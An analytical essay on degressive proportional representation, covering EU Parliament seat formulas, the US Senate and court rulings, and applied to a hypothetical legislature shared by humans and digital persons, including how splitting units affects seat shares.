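| Cambridge Compromise | 6 | 19 | 96 |
| Power Compromise | 6 | 22 | 96 |
| 2024-2029 allocation | 6 | 21 | 96 |

The Power Compromise would move only seven seats, so the negotiated seat numbers must already lie close to a smooth curve. That makes the formula easier for governments to accept, but doesn't show the curve is fair. Pukelsheim and Grimmett concede that the adjusted units have no reasonable interpretation. They ask whether Malta's 42,439 units mean that only 8% of the Maltese count, or that only 8% of each Maltese person counts, and find neither reading helpful.

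Participants in the 2011 Cambridge meeting had seen the same weakness. They knew that a power function could follow the existing seat numbers more closely, but thought it arbitrary and hard to explain to citizens. Pukelsheim and Grimmett, who led the meeting, still regard the Cambridge Compromise as more transparent. They expect it to become usable again if the EU grows so much that no country is entitled to 96 seats, because the power would then be 1 and the adjustment would disappear.

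### Square roots and EU-wide lists

Müller, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, proposes making seats proportional to the square root of each country's population, a rule that also has a mathematical justification. A country with four times as many people as another would have twice as many seats, unless the six-seat minimum applied. Germany would drop to 68 seats, Sweden would rise to 24 and Malta would keep six. Malta would then have about 13.7 times as many seats per resident as Germany.

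Müller would accept this greater inequality between countries because another part of the plan would restore equality between parties. Countries would elect their own members as they do now, but at least 75 of the 751 seats would go to candidates from EU-wide lists. Each European party would receive enough of these list seats to bring its share of the whole chamber into line with its share of the vote across the EU.

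In Müller's simplified example, party A wins 35% of the vote but only 56 national seats, while party B wins 33% and gets 60 because its voters live in over-represented countries. If there are 20 EU-wide seats, A receives nine and B receives one, which puts A ahead by 65 to 61. With only seven EU-wide seats, B would stay ahead by 60 to 59.

Parliament proposed 28 EU-wide seats in 2022, but they would not have corrected anything, because parties would have shared them in proportion to their votes, preserving B's lead. A full correction would answer the objection in the German Federal Constitutional Court's 2009 Lisbon judgment that a majority in Parliament might not represent a majority of citizens.

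Whether EU-wide lists would suit humans and digital persons would depend on how the two groups voted. If both supported the same parties, humans could have extra members without changing which party came first. But if humans feared for their interests and voted for a party of their own, its rivals would receive list seats until its advantage was offset or the seats ran out, and humans would lose protection when they were most likely to need it.

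### Why governments still negotiate

A permanent formula would spare governments a negotiation every five years, but some countries would lose seats, and every government has a veto. In *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament*, their January 2024 draft of Parliament's position, the MEPs Ana Collado Jiménez and Niklas Nienaß attribute the repeated negotiations to every country's wish to lose as few seats and gain as many as possible. They say the Cambridge Compromise failed to win support because critics objected to medium-sized countries losing seats, and changes to the Council's voting rules that might have compensated those countries would have required a treaty amendment.

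Britain's departure in 2020 let governments postpone the problem. According to *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (Subotić and Dimitrov, 2026), other countries received 27 of Britain's 73 seats at once, and the EU kept the other 46 in reserve. It handed out 15 of those for the 2024 election, so twelve countries gained seats and none lost any.

The bargaining over those 15 seats did not follow a formula. In June 2023 Parliament proposed a chamber of 716, with 11 new seats for nine countries that had too few for their size. It took no seats from over-represented countries and rejected an amendment that would have given Belgium a 22nd seat, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament recommends a 716 seat chamber for 2024 2029 legislature*. The European Council then added four more seats, including a 22nd for Belgium. Loránt Vincze, who helped draft Parliament's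 proposal, complained in a statement carried by IEU Monitoring that the European Council had not consulted Parliament about the four extra seats.

The preamble to the same decision calls on Parliament to propose, by the end of 2026, an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" method for allocating seats. It sets no penalty for missing that date. A separate article requires Parliament to propose new seat numbers for the 2029 election, if possible by the end of 2027, which it could do by negotiating again.

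Collado Jiménez and Nienaß favoured a combination of base seats, proportional seats and seats based on square roots, but their draft had only the word "placeholder" where the formula should have gone. Committee members responded with well over a hundred amendments, which Parltrack's *Permanent system for the allocation of seats in the European Parliament* reproduces. One praised the Power Compromise and another left the choice of formula to the next Parliament. A third proposed a different power formula, with an adjustment meant to let every country keep at least its current seats.

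The committee did not finish before the June 2024 election. That October its new chair, Sven Simon, told EUobserver (*AFCO*, 2024) that there was still "no clear mathematical formula". In January 2026 Subotić and Dimitrov still expected political bargaining to settle the numbers. The committee votes listed on the European Parliament's *Votes* page for February and March concerned other matters. By early December Parliament had apparently not proposed a method, with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

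The European precedent is looser than the Senate's fixed rule. A country's share of the European Parliament depends on what the other governments will accept, within set limits. Collado Jiménez and Nienaß note that an infinite number of formulas would satisfy those limits. Someone who wanted to use degressive proportionality to over-represent humans would still have to choose one of these formulas and defend it.

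### What enlargement would change

If the EU admits more countries, governments will find it harder to avoid taking seats from one another. Subotić and Dimitrov estimate that six Western Balkan countries would receive 62 seats if they all joined before 2029. Serbia would get 17, the same number as Bulgaria, and Montenegro would get the minimum of six. The Parliament would then have 782 members, 31 above the treaty's limit.

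Governments could permit this until the next election, as they have before. When Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007, the chamber temporarily grew to 785 members, above the limit of 732 at the time. But the chamber eventually has to return to its limit. After Croatia joined in 2013, Germany dropped from 99 seats to 96 and twelve other countries lost one each. Subotić and Dimitrov expect similar cuts after a Western Balkan enlargement. In their simulation, the five largest countries lose two or three seats each, while those close to the minimum generally keep theirs.

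Large countries give up the most seats because each country's minimum is set aside first. Six seats for each of 27 countries take up 162, or 22% of a full chamber of 751. With 40 countries they would take up 240, or 32%, leaving fewer to distribute by population. The Cambridge meeting discussed lowering the minimum to five once there were 32 member countries, so that guaranteed seats never exceeded a quarter of the total.

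Müller opposes lowering the minimum number of seats per country because it would leave parties in small countries without members, and opposes a larger chamber because it would work badly. The remaining option is to accept greater inequality in representation. Under the Cambridge Compromise, the ratio of people per member in the largest country to people per member in the smallest would rise from 9.7 to 10.0 in a union of 35 countries. It would reach 18.1 in a union of 40 that included Türkiye, with 85 million people, and Iceland, with fewer than 400,000.

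Base seats also reward division, as the Senate's equal seats do. If Germany split into two countries of equal size, the Cambridge Compromise would entitle each to 61 seats at the current divisor. Germans would then have 122 seats instead of 96, until the divisor was adjusted to bring the Parliament's total back down. If the second country had to apply for membership like any other, the existing member states could prevent this by refusing to admit it.

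## What each rule would give humans as their share of persons falls

Suppose a constitution put all humans in one unit and all digital persons in another, then divided a chamber's seats between the two. The humans' share of seats, s, would depend only on the rule and on h, the fraction of persons who are human.

Under the Senate's rule both units have the same number of seats, so s is one half whatever h is.

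Under a square-root rule, such as the one Müller proposes for the European Parliament, each unit's seats are proportional to the square root of its population. The total number of persons cancels out, which leaves

s = √h / (√h + √(1 − h)).

When humans are 1% of persons, √0.01 is 0.1 and √0.99 is 0.995, so s is 0.1/1.095, or 9.1%.

The Cambridge Compromise gives each unit five base seats and divides the rest in proportion to population. In a chamber of 720 seats with humans and digital persons as the two units, ten would be base seats and 710 would remain. Humans would have 5 + 710h seats before rounding, where h is their share of persons. If that share were 1%, they would have 12.1 seats, or 1.7% of the chamber.

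| Humans as a share of persons | Equal seats | Square-root weights | Five base seats each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% (w = 9) | 25% (w = 3) | 10.6% (w = 1.06) |
| 1% | 50% (w = 99) | 9.1% (w = 9.9) | 1.7% (w = 1.7) |
| 0.1% | 50% (w = 999) | 3.1% (w = 32) | 0.8% (w = 8) |
| One in a million | 50% (w = 999,999) | 0.1% (w = 1,000) | 0.7% (w = 6,994) |

The relative weight w, seats per human divided by seats per digital person, rises under all three rules as humans become scarcer, but only equal seats keep the human share of the chamber stable. With square roots, once h is small, a hundredfold fall in h cuts the human seat share about tenfold. Base seats make almost no difference while humans are numerous, but they guarantee humans at least five of 720 seats. They give humans more seats than square roots do only when fewer than about one person in 20,000 is human.

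Neither the square-root rule nor the base-seat rule would give a small human minority a veto. To hold a third of the seats, humans would need to be at least a fifth of all persons under the square-root rule and about 33% under the base-seat rule. If eight billion humans shared an electorate with a trillion digital persons, humans would have 360 of 720 seats under equal representation, about 59 under the square-root rule and about 11 under the base-seat rule.

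Equal and proportional seats are two ends of one scale, which Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim (2011), in *A Power-Weighted Variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise*, explored with the EU's populations. They gave each country five base seats, raised its population to an exponent E, and divided the remaining seats in proportion to the results. With E at 0.01, every country from Malta to Germany had 27 or 28 seats. With E at 1, Germany had 104 and Malta six. For two units and no base seats, the same method gives

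w = [(1 − h)/h]^(1 − E).

An exponent of 0 produces equal seats, one half produces the square-root rule, and 1 produces proportional seats. For any exponent between 0 and 1, w grows without limit as h falls, but s still shrinks towards zero, though more slowly than with proportional seats.

These figures leave out the EU's cap of 96 seats per country, because two capped units could never fill a chamber of 720. With the cap, at the current divisor of 754,000 people per seat, any unit with more than about 69 million people would get 96 seats, so eight billion humans and a trillion digital persons would have equal seats. Even if humans had only the treaty minimum of six seats, they would hold 5.9% of the resulting 102. The cap now limits Germany in a parliament with 26 other countries, but if it were applied to a unit containing nearly everyone, it would have most of the effect of the Senate's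 rule.

### Copying the rule or copying the ratio

The Senate could serve as a precedent for extra human seats in two ways. On the rule reading, it supports the rule itself, so if equal seats per unit are legitimate for states, they are also legitimate for a human unit and a digital one, whatever relative weight results. On the ratio reading, it supports only weights of about the size already in use, and a much larger weight would need its own justification.

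The ratio reading sets a point at which humans would have to give up half the chamber. At half the seats, s/(1 − s) is 1, so w = (1 − h)/h and therefore

h = 1/(1 + w).

Wyoming has 66.8 times as many senators per person as California, the largest such ratio between any two states. If humans had the same advantage over digital persons, they could keep at least half the seats until they fell below 1/67.8 of all persons, about 1.5%.

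For the European Parliament, the populations behind the 2024-2029 allocation gave a largest weight of 10 and a threshold of about 9%. Germany had 83.5 million people in January 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Where is the EU's population growing the most?*), and Malta had 588,254 at the end of 2025 (National Statistics Office, 2026, *World Population Day*). That makes about 869,800 people per seat in Germany and 98,000 in Malta, so the largest weight is now 8.9 and the threshold is 10.1%.

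Wyoming and Malta may be the wrong comparison, though. Wyoming has a weight of 67 but only two of 100 seats, so it can't block anything alone. Humans with half a chamber would have the weight of a tiny state and the power of a large coalition, and no group in either legislature has both. The 25 smallest states together hold half the Senate, but they have 16.1% of the people, so their weight is much lower than Wyoming's.

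| Existing inequality | Relative weight | Humans could hold half the seats until they fell to |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming against California | 66.8 | 1.5% |
| Malta against Germany | 8.9 | 10.1% |
| The 25 smallest US states against the other 25 | 5.2 | 16.1% |
| The 22 smallest EU countries against the other five | 1.9 | 35% |

For someone who wants a human veto, the last two rows are the closer precedents, and they run out much sooner.

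If the weight w stayed fixed after humans crossed the threshold, their share of seats would be wh/(wh + 1 − h), where h is their share of persons. At a weight of 66.8, they would have 40% of the seats when they were 1% of persons and 6.3% when they were 0.1%. At one in a million they would have 0.007%, or a twentieth of a seat in a chamber of 720, so the ratio reading would not support even one human member.

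Present ratios are also an odd choice of limit, since nobody chose them. Malta's weight fell mainly because its population grew while it kept six seats. The National Statistics Office reports that in 2025 the country gained 13,906 people through net migration and 98 through births exceeding deaths. It is hard to see why people moving to Malta should reduce what humans may claim against digital persons. In the Senate, the largest weight was 12.7 in 1790 and 172 in 1900, so a human minority of 1% could have cited the Senate of 1900, but not that of 1790, as a precedent for holding half the seats. Müller writes that there is no objective limit to the electoral inequality a parliament can accept, though he expects further increases to endanger its legitimacy at some point.

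The rule reading fits the American constitution better, because Article V protects equal suffrage without mentioning population, and the rule stayed in force while the largest weight rose more than thirteenfold. But the same logic would give half a chamber to one surviving human and half to a trillion digital persons. Anyone who finds that absurd has accepted that the ratio matters, and needs a reason for setting the limit at one ratio rather than another.

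European law is less open-ended, because the European Council's decision on seat numbers requires the allocation to be degressive while "reflecting as closely as possible the sizes of the respective populations". Anyone who relied on the European rule to argue for extra human seats would also have to accept that clause.

Grimmett and colleagues are also cautious about their formula, conceding that weighting populations by a power conflicts with the principle of equal voting power. They defend it as a transitional measure because the distortion would fade as the EU grew. The distortion would instead keep growing if the formula were applied to a shrinking human minority.

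### How splitting defeats a degressive rule

These results all assume that digital persons stay in a single unit. With 100 humans and 10,000 digital persons under square-root weights, the humans' weight is √100 = 10 and the digital persons' is √10,000 = 100, so humans have 10/110 of the seats, or 9.1%. If the digital persons divide into 100 units of 100, each unit has a weight of 10, the same as the human unit, and together they have 1,000. The humans' share falls to 10/1,010, or 1%, which is their proportional share.

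Even smaller digital units would give humans less than their share of persons. If each digital person were a separate unit with a weight of 1, humans would have 10/10,010 of the seats, about 0.1%, and one human would have a tenth of a digital person's representation. This is because a degressive rule favours the members of the smallest units, and humans would no longer be among them.

| Digital units of equal size | Human share, equal seats | Human share, square-root weights | Human share, five base seats each |
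|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 20% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | Base seats exceed the chamber |

The rules give the same result at 100 units because every unit then has 100 members, and any formula based only on population must give them the same number of seats. Base seats best protect the number of seats humans hold. Humans would drop from 12 seats to seven at that point and would keep at least five until there were 144 units, when the base seats would use up all 720.

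The weakness follows from the shape of the formulas. Let A(p) be the seats that a formula gives a unit of p persons before rounding. The formula is concave if its graph never bends upwards, so that each additional person brings no more seats than the one before. Formally, for any populations p and q and any fraction λ between 0 and 1,

A(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ λA(p) + (1 − λ)A(q).

Suppose a unit of p persons splits into parts of λp and (1 − λ)p. Setting q = 0 gives a lower limit for one part, and exchanging λ and 1 − λ gives one for the other:

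A(λp) ≥ λA(p) + (1 − λ)A(0)

A((1 − λ)p) ≥ (1 − λ)A(p) + λA(0)

Adding the two lines yields

A(λp) + A((1 − λ)p) ≥ A(p) + A(0).

Together, the parts are therefore entitled to at least as many seats as the whole plus A(0), the number the formula gives a unit with nobody in it. Under the Cambridge Compromise A(0) is five, so a unit that splits in two gains five seats if it was below the cap, or more if the cap had limited its seats. Under the square-root rule A(0) is zero, but splitting still brings a gain because the curve bends downwards everywhere. Splitting a unit in half multiplies its combined weight by √2, or about 1.41. Since the chamber has a fixed number of seats, a larger entitlement for digital persons leaves humans with a smaller share.

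Switching to another European formula would be unlikely to help, because splitting a unit never reduces its total seats under any formula that meets the EU's revised definition of degressive proportionality. Grimmett notes that every concave formula under which seats never fall as population rises meets this definition. Some formulas that are not concave meet it too, such as strict proportionality with a guaranteed minimum. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2011), in *Mathematical aspects of degressive proportionality*, prove the result for these as well, using only the fact that a larger unit has no more seats per person than a smaller one. If units of s and t persons merge, the merged unit has no more seats per person than either had before, so it cannot have more seats than the two had together.

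The allocation of seats has been compared to a progressive income tax, with population as income before tax and seats as income after tax. Under such a tax, two people taxed as one on their combined income would keep no more than they did separately, and one person who could split an income among several taxpayers might keep more.

A guaranteed minimum is the least vulnerable of these formulas to splitting. If every unit had at least six seats and larger units had seats in strict proportion to population, a large digital unit would gain nothing by splitting until some of its parts were small enough to need the minimum. But the rule would guarantee humans only their own six seats.

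Giving every unit equal seats is the rule most vulnerable to splitting. Each unit has c seats whatever its size, so a unit that splits in two gets 2c. With one human unit and k digital units, humans hold 1/(k + 1) of the chamber, so 99 digital units would leave them 1%. Congress used this effect when it admitted Dakota as two states, with four senators instead of two.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden 2019) proves that no cleverer formula avoids the problem. It studies how a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin should share a fixed reward among "miners", who contribute computing power to the network. A miner can pose as several by opening more accounts, and several miners can pool their power and pose as one. Sharing the reward by the square root of each miner's power discourages pooling but rewards opening extra accounts. Sharing it by the square of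 each miner's power rewards pooling instead. Only the proportional rule treats all miners alike, pays out the whole reward, and gives no miner a reason to split into several accounts or to join a pool that divides its proceeds by power.

The proof carries over to seats, apart from rounding. If every unit has one member, equal treatment gives them all equal seats. Suppose one unit has m members and the rest have one each. If the large unit had more than m persons' proportional share, m single persons would gain by merging to form it. If it had less, its members would gain by splitting into single persons. It must therefore have exactly its proportional share, and repeating the argument for each additional large unit extends the result to any set of units.

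So humans could keep extra seats only if the constitution gave up one of these conditions. It could single out the human unit by name or restrict how units form. Leaving seats empty would not help, because Chen and colleagues also show that rules that can hold back part of the reward must still give everyone the same amount per unit of power if they meet a slightly stricter test against pooling.

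### Who may form a unit

The most direct safeguard is to calculate the digital persons' seats from their combined population and make any subdivisions share that total. Digital persons would then have 90.9% of the seats in the square-root example and half under equal representation, whether they formed one unit or 10,000. They could still form as many constituencies as they liked, because this would redistribute only their own seats.

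A veto over new units, like the one each EU government has over new members, would also protect humans if it covered the division of existing units as well as the admission of new ones. It would be less targeted, because humans could also block a division that digital persons wanted for reasons unrelated to seats, such as a dispute between two communities with little in common.

A minimum size for digital units would protect humans less. If no digital unit could be smaller than the human one, humans would always get at least their proportional share. But they would get no more than that if digital persons formed 100 units, each the same size as the human one.

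Humans could also divide. If the 100 humans formed 100 units of one, their combined square-root weight would rise from 10 to 100, and they would hold half the seats against an undivided digital unit of 10,000. If the digital persons also split into units of one, every person would have a weight of 1, and humans would hold about 1% of the seats, as they would under one person, one vote.

If only one group split into more units, it could control the chamber even as a minority. With equal seats for every unit, 100 one-person human units would hold 99% of the seats against a single digital unit, so any limit on splitting would have to apply to humans too.

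## Whether unequal representation is accepted or only tolerated

The argument from precedent assumes that existing unequal chambers are legitimate, which can mean three different things. A chamber is legally valid if current law provides for it. It has public acquiescence if people obey its laws without revolting, whatever they think of how its seats are divided. It is morally justified only if the inequality rests on reasons that even the under-represented ought to accept.

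Someone designing a legislature for humans and digital persons needs a moral justification for over-representing humans. American law does not bind a new constitution, and Californians' tolerance of the Senate shows at most that digital persons might tolerate unequal representation too. The US Constitution's special protection of equal Senate votes does not show that they are fair either. *The Senate* (Baker and Dinkin, 1997) notes that the original text gave similar protection until 1808 to two other provisions, one of which stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. That provision was valid law, and the voters of the time tolerated it.

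### Reynolds v. Sims and the federal exception

In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could copy the federal Senate. Alabama had not reapportioned its legislature for over 60 years. Bullock County, with 13,462 people, had two seats in the state's lower house, while Marshall County, with 48,018, had one, so a Bullock resident's vote carried about seven times the weight of a Marshall resident's. After voters sued, the legislature proposed giving each of the 67 counties one state senator and dividing the lower house partly by population.

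The Court rejected both the old plan and the new one. Chief Justice Earl Warren imagined a law that counted some residents' votes two, five or ten times. He argued that nobody could defend such a law, and that districts with unequal populations have the same effect. The Court held that seats in both chambers of a state legislature must be apportioned by population, because the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. It reasoned that equal votes for one chamber would mean little if a minority could use the other to veto what the majority wanted.

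Warren added that the Constitution had ways of protecting minorities other than "giving them majority control of state legislatures". Reserving half the seats in a chamber for humans would not give them majority control, but his complaint about vetoes would still apply.

A footnote to the opinion describes a dispute much like one that might arise between humans and a growing digital population. In the early nineteenth century, seaboard cities in some eastern and southern states had more seats than their populations justified, and they bitterly opposed giving more seats to the growing inland areas. Warren thought such inequality unconstitutional whichever side gained from it.

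Alabama's plan was defended on the ground that the US Senate works the same way. Warren replied that the original states had been independent and had given up only part of their sovereignty, whereas a state creates its own counties. The large and small states had also needed to compromise to form a union at all. The founders had not meant Congress to be a model for state legislatures either. The Northwest Ordinance, adopted in the same year the Constitution was written, guaranteed proportional representation in the legislatures of new territories, and the original constitutions of 36 states based both chambers wholly or mainly on population.

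These reasons explain how the Senate came to exist and why Alabama could not cite it, but they don't explain why it is fair to Californians. Baker and Dinkin object that "historical explanation is not contemporary justification". They also point out that the Court, elsewhere in the same opinion, refused to accept history alone as an excuse for unequal state districts.

The ruling in Reynolds v. Sims gives little support for extra human seats. Chief Justice Warren dismissed many appeals to the federal example as "after-the-fact rationalization". If an existing country wrote a human unit into its constitution, the country would have created that unit, as Alabama created its counties. The unit would not be an independent body that had agreed to join.

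Fishkin (2012), in *Weightless Votes*, doubts that unequal districts are wrong because they give people's votes unequal weight. If weight means the chance of casting the deciding vote, it depends far more on how close elections are than on how many people live in the district. If it means the chance of being on the winning side, the size of the district is irrelevant. He concludes that equal districts protect the power of groups, by stopping a small group in rural Tennessee from electing as many representatives as a much larger one in Memphis.

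On this view, a relative weight of 999 would mainly harm digital persons as a group, who would elect half a chamber instead of nearly all of it. It would do little harm to any single digital person, whose vote would almost never decide anything under either rule. The human share of seats would therefore be a better measure than relative weight of what humans were asking for.

### Colorado's vote for an unequal senate

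The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. Colorado Gen. Assembly*, decided on the same day as *Reynolds*, concerned an unequal chamber that voters had chosen. In November 1962 Coloradans voted on two constitutional amendments. Amendment 8 would have based both chambers essentially on population. Amendment 7 did so only for the lower house and left a senate in which counties with 33.2% of the people could elect a majority. Most voters in every county, including the under-represented counties around Denver, preferred Amendment 7.

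The Court struck it down anyway. It held that the right to an equal vote belongs to each citizen, so it cannot be infringed "simply because a majority of the people choose that it be".

The justices also doubted that the result showed support for an unequal senate. Under the old rules, each Denver voter had to choose eight senators and 17 representatives for the whole city. Amendment 7 would have divided Denver into districts with one member each, while Amendment 8 would largely have kept the long ballots. Some people may have voted for Amendment 7 to get a local representative and accepted the unequal senate that came with it. The US Senate's popularity is even harder to judge, since Americans have never had a separate vote on equal representation for the states.

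Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, attacked the exception for the US Senate. He argued that if the Senate was acceptable as a compromise written into the Constitution, Colorado's arrangement should be acceptable too, since the state's voters had just written it into their own constitution by an overwhelming vote. Colorado's senate was also less unequal than the federal one. He thought the people should have some freedom in designing one chamber if the other followed population.

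Clark's comparison is hard to answer by appealing to consent, because Coloradans agreed to their senate far more recently and directly than anyone now living has agreed to the federal one. The main remaining difference is the states' former sovereignty, but Warren conceded that almost three quarters of them had never been sovereign.

A digital majority might likewise vote to under-represent itself. That would be easier to defend morally than a human minority keeping half the seats against the majority's wishes, though under *Lucas* the majority's consent would make no legal difference. Digital persons who voted against the arrangement would still have a complaint, and those created afterwards would have had no say. In Colorado, the inequality was already growing because cities were gaining people while many rural districts were losing them. William Doyle, a federal judge, had warned earlier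 in the case that such an advantage can survive as "a vestige of the dead past".

### The Lisbon judgment

In June 2009, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on whether Germany could ratify the Lisbon Treaty. The judges found the treaty compatible with the German constitution, although they did not think the European Parliament gave European citizens equal representation. They observed that federal states generally tolerate such large inequalities only in a second chamber, not in the chamber that represents the people as a whole.

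The judges concluded that the European Parliament represents the separate peoples of the member countries, each with its allotted number of members, rather than a single European people, and that the principle of one person, one vote applies only within a people. They could accept unequal votes because the member countries remained sovereign and had given the EU only limited powers. National parliaments, elected by equal votes, still supplied most of the EU's democratic authority. This defence of unequal votes would fail if the EU became a federal state.

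Applying this reasoning to extra seats for humans would mean treating humans and digital persons as separate peoples, each with its own legislature that kept most of the power. The shared chamber would then decide relatively little. But humans would want extra seats chiefly in a legislature that decided major questions, such as who owns what and how large a basic income everyone receives. The German judges would expect equal votes in such a legislature.

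### How much inequality other courts allow

The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, recommends in its 2002 *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* that the number of people per seat in a constituency differ from the average by no more than 10%. The difference should not exceed 15% except in special circumstances, such as the protection of a geographically concentrated minority. These limits apply at least to lower chambers and to regional and local elections, so the US Senate, as an upper chamber, does not break them.

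Canada's Supreme Court accepted more inequality in 1991 than the US Supreme Court had in *Reynolds*. Saskatchewan had let the populations of its southern districts differ from the average by up to 25%, and those of its two northern districts by up to 50%. The judges upheld the boundaries by six votes to three. Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for the majority that the right to vote is a right to "effective representation". She considered equal voting power the first condition of this, but thought that geography, a community's history and interests, or minority representation could justify some departure from it. Humans outnumbered by digital persons would find this ruling more useful than *Reynolds*, because it lets a Canadian court count the protection of a minority as a reason for unequal districts.

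In Japan, groups of lawyers regularly sue to annul national elections over the "vote-value disparity", the number of voters per seat in the most crowded constituency divided by the number in the least crowded. Judges can find an election constitutional, unconstitutional, or in an "unconstitutional state", meaning the inequality is too large but parliament has not yet had a reasonable time to correct it.

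| Election | Chamber | Largest disparity | Supreme Court's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Lower | 2.30 | Unconstitutional state |
| 2013 | Upper | 4.77 | Unconstitutional state |
| 2019 | Upper | 3.00 | Constitutional |
| 2022 | Upper | 3.03 | Constitutional |
| 2024 | Lower | 2.06 | Constitutional |
| 2025 | Upper | 3.13 | Unconstitutional state |

In the latest ruling, on 11 November 2026, ten of the 15 justices found the upper-house election of July 2025 to be in an unconstitutional state, according to *(Update) Japan Top Court Rules 2025 Election in Unconstitutional State* (2026), a report by the news agency Jiji Press. The court had never before reached that finding for an upper-house election with a disparity below 4.

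The disparity had risen only from 3.03 to 3.13 since the 2022 election, which the court upheld (The Japan Times, 2023), so the increase alone is unlikely to explain the change. When the court upheld the 2019 election, the presiding justice credited parliament with trying to reduce the inequality (The Japan Times, 2020). Parliament then held the 2022 and 2025 elections under the same framework. The justices seem more tolerant of an inequality that legislators are working to reduce than of one they have left to grow.

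Some of the earlier reduction came from merging neighbouring prefectures, Japan's main regional units, into joint upper-house districts, which parliament began doing in 2016. Kobe Shimbun's *最高裁、昨年参院選「違憲状態」* (2026) reports that the new ruling is the first since then to find an unconstitutional state, and that it is likely to put pressure on parliament to revise the system. In Japan, being a second chamber does not excuse unequal representation, and a small prefecture may have to share a member with its neighbour.

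Japan's most recent national election, for the lower house in February 2026, had a disparity of 2.1. By June, high courts had upheld it in all 16 lawsuits, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Lower House Election Ruled Constitutional in All Lawsuits* (2026).

The Japanese rulings are also an unusually clear case of legal toleration. Even when the Supreme Court declared lower-house districts outright unconstitutional, in 1976 and 1985, it let the election results stand, and the parliaments elected from those districts went on making valid laws.

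The formula h = 1/(1 + w) gives the smallest share of the population at which humans would still hold half the seats under each of these limits.

| Limit or accepted inequality | Largest ratio of people per seat | Humans could hold half the seats until they fell to |
|---|---|---|
| Venice Commission, 15% either side of the average | 1.35 | 42.5% |
| Saskatchewan's southern districts, 25% either side | 1.67 | 37.5% |
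| Japan's upper house in 2022 | 3.03 | 24.8% |

A Maltese member of the European Parliament represents 10.1% as many people as a German member, and a Wyoming senator represents 1.5% as many as a California senator. Courts that were free to decide how much inequality to allow have accepted far less than exists in either chamber. The US Constitution prescribes equal seats for each state, so no American court can order the Senate to follow population, and the Senate's survival doesn't show that judges find its inequality reasonable.

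### The case against the Senate

The law professor Suzanna Sherry argues in *Our Unconstitutional Senate* (1995) that equal state representation in the Senate would "undoubtedly be unconstitutional" if the Constitution did not require it. The Supreme Court has struck down districts for the House of Representatives whose populations differed by at most 0.7%, though it has upheld much larger differences in a state legislature.

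Sherry rejects the defence that the Senate is harmless because laws also need the consent of the House. Her example is the confirmation of Clarence Thomas in 1991, in which the House had no vote. The senators in favour represented 48% of the population, counting half a state's population on each side when its two senators disagreed. If one of his supporters from New York and one from California had voted against him, the Senate would have tied at 50 to 50 and the vice president would presumably have confirmed him, even though his opponents would have represented 62% of the population.

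In ordinary lawmaking, the House offsets the Senate's inequality less than its proportional seats suggest. Baker and Dinkin measured this with the Shapley-Shubik index. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which that voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. After the 1990 census, California had 29.7 times as many people as Rhode Island and 32.5 times its power in the House, but the two states had equal power in the Senate. In Congress as a whole, California had only 7.4 times Rhode Island's power, so Rhode Island had about four times as much power per resident. The index leaves out practical advantages such as seniority and committee posts.

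The same method can be applied to a legislature in which humans are 1% of the electorate, with 1% of the seats in a proportional lower chamber and half the seats in an upper one. If each group votes as a block and a bill needs a majority in both chambers, neither group can pass anything alone. Each group supplies the decisive votes in one of the two possible voting orders, so humans have half the power in the whole legislature, the same share as they would have in the upper chamber alone.

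Baker and Dinkin would give states Senate seats in proportion to population and require more than a simple majority to pass a bill. The Senate would still restrain hasty laws, and any large enough minority could block a bill, wherever its members lived. Humans could not rely on this for long, because with 1% of the seats they could not block a bill even if it needed nine tenths of the votes.

In *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* (2001), Robert Dahl argued that residents of small states already have the same constitutional rights as everyone else, as well as state governments with powers of their own, and questioned why they should have extra protection. If some minorities do need it, a defender of the Senate has to explain why living in a small state should qualify someone for it when being poor or belonging to a persecuted race does not. A defender of extra representation for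 humans could argue that humans have the kind of endangered interest Madison had in mind, but would still have to explain why no minority among the digital persons deserved the same treatment.

### The case for state equality

Supporters of equal state seats hold that political fairness applies to states as well as individuals. Natelson (2021) writes in *Defending the Constitution* that the framers wanted government to be impartial towards both persons and states, and based one chamber on each principle. He argues that fair treatment of every region has helped hold the country together for over 230 years.

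The historical evidence for that claim is mixed. The Senate already gave every state equal votes when eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861. Natelson attributes the Civil War to one region's belief that it was not being treated fairly. If that is correct, equal votes in the Senate had not reassured that region.

He also argues that legislators make better decisions when two chambers examine a proposal from different perspectives, and that basing both on population would lose some of this variety. Warren had answered a similar argument in *Reynolds* by saying that two chambers can differ in size, length of terms and shape of districts while both follow population. This answer works less well for humans and digital persons. If nearly all voters were digital, almost any proportional chamber would be digital too, and its members might know little about what it is like to need food or to grow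 old.

Natelson's most contentious argument is that big cities govern themselves badly. He writes that people in smaller places are more likely to own their homes, know their politicians personally and take a sober view of public affairs. Even if he were right about cities, many people in small states live in them, and many Californians live elsewhere. The argument would also be dangerous for humans to borrow, because it makes representation depend on good political judgement. Digital persons might well have better judgement than humans, in which case humans would deserve less than their proportional share.

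He is more convincing when he says that votes are only one source of political influence. Large cities have national media, wealthy donors and crowds that are easy to organise, so extra Senate seats partly compensate people who live far from those cities. Whether this argument would help humans depends on who held the other sources of influence. If humans still owned most of the wealth and ran most of the institutions, digital persons would have the better claim to compensation.

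The fear of oppression applies more easily to humans among digital persons. Natelson warns that without equal state seats, a coalition of the populous northeastern and Pacific states "could inflict almost anything on the rest of us". Equal seats are an imprecise defence against this, since they also strengthen small states within the coalition, such as Rhode Island, and do nothing for people in Texas, a large state outside it. They also let a coalition of small states oppress the others, at least where the Senate acts without the House. Seats reserved for humans would be more precise, because they would represent everyone in the group at risk and nobody else.

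## Territorial units and group membership

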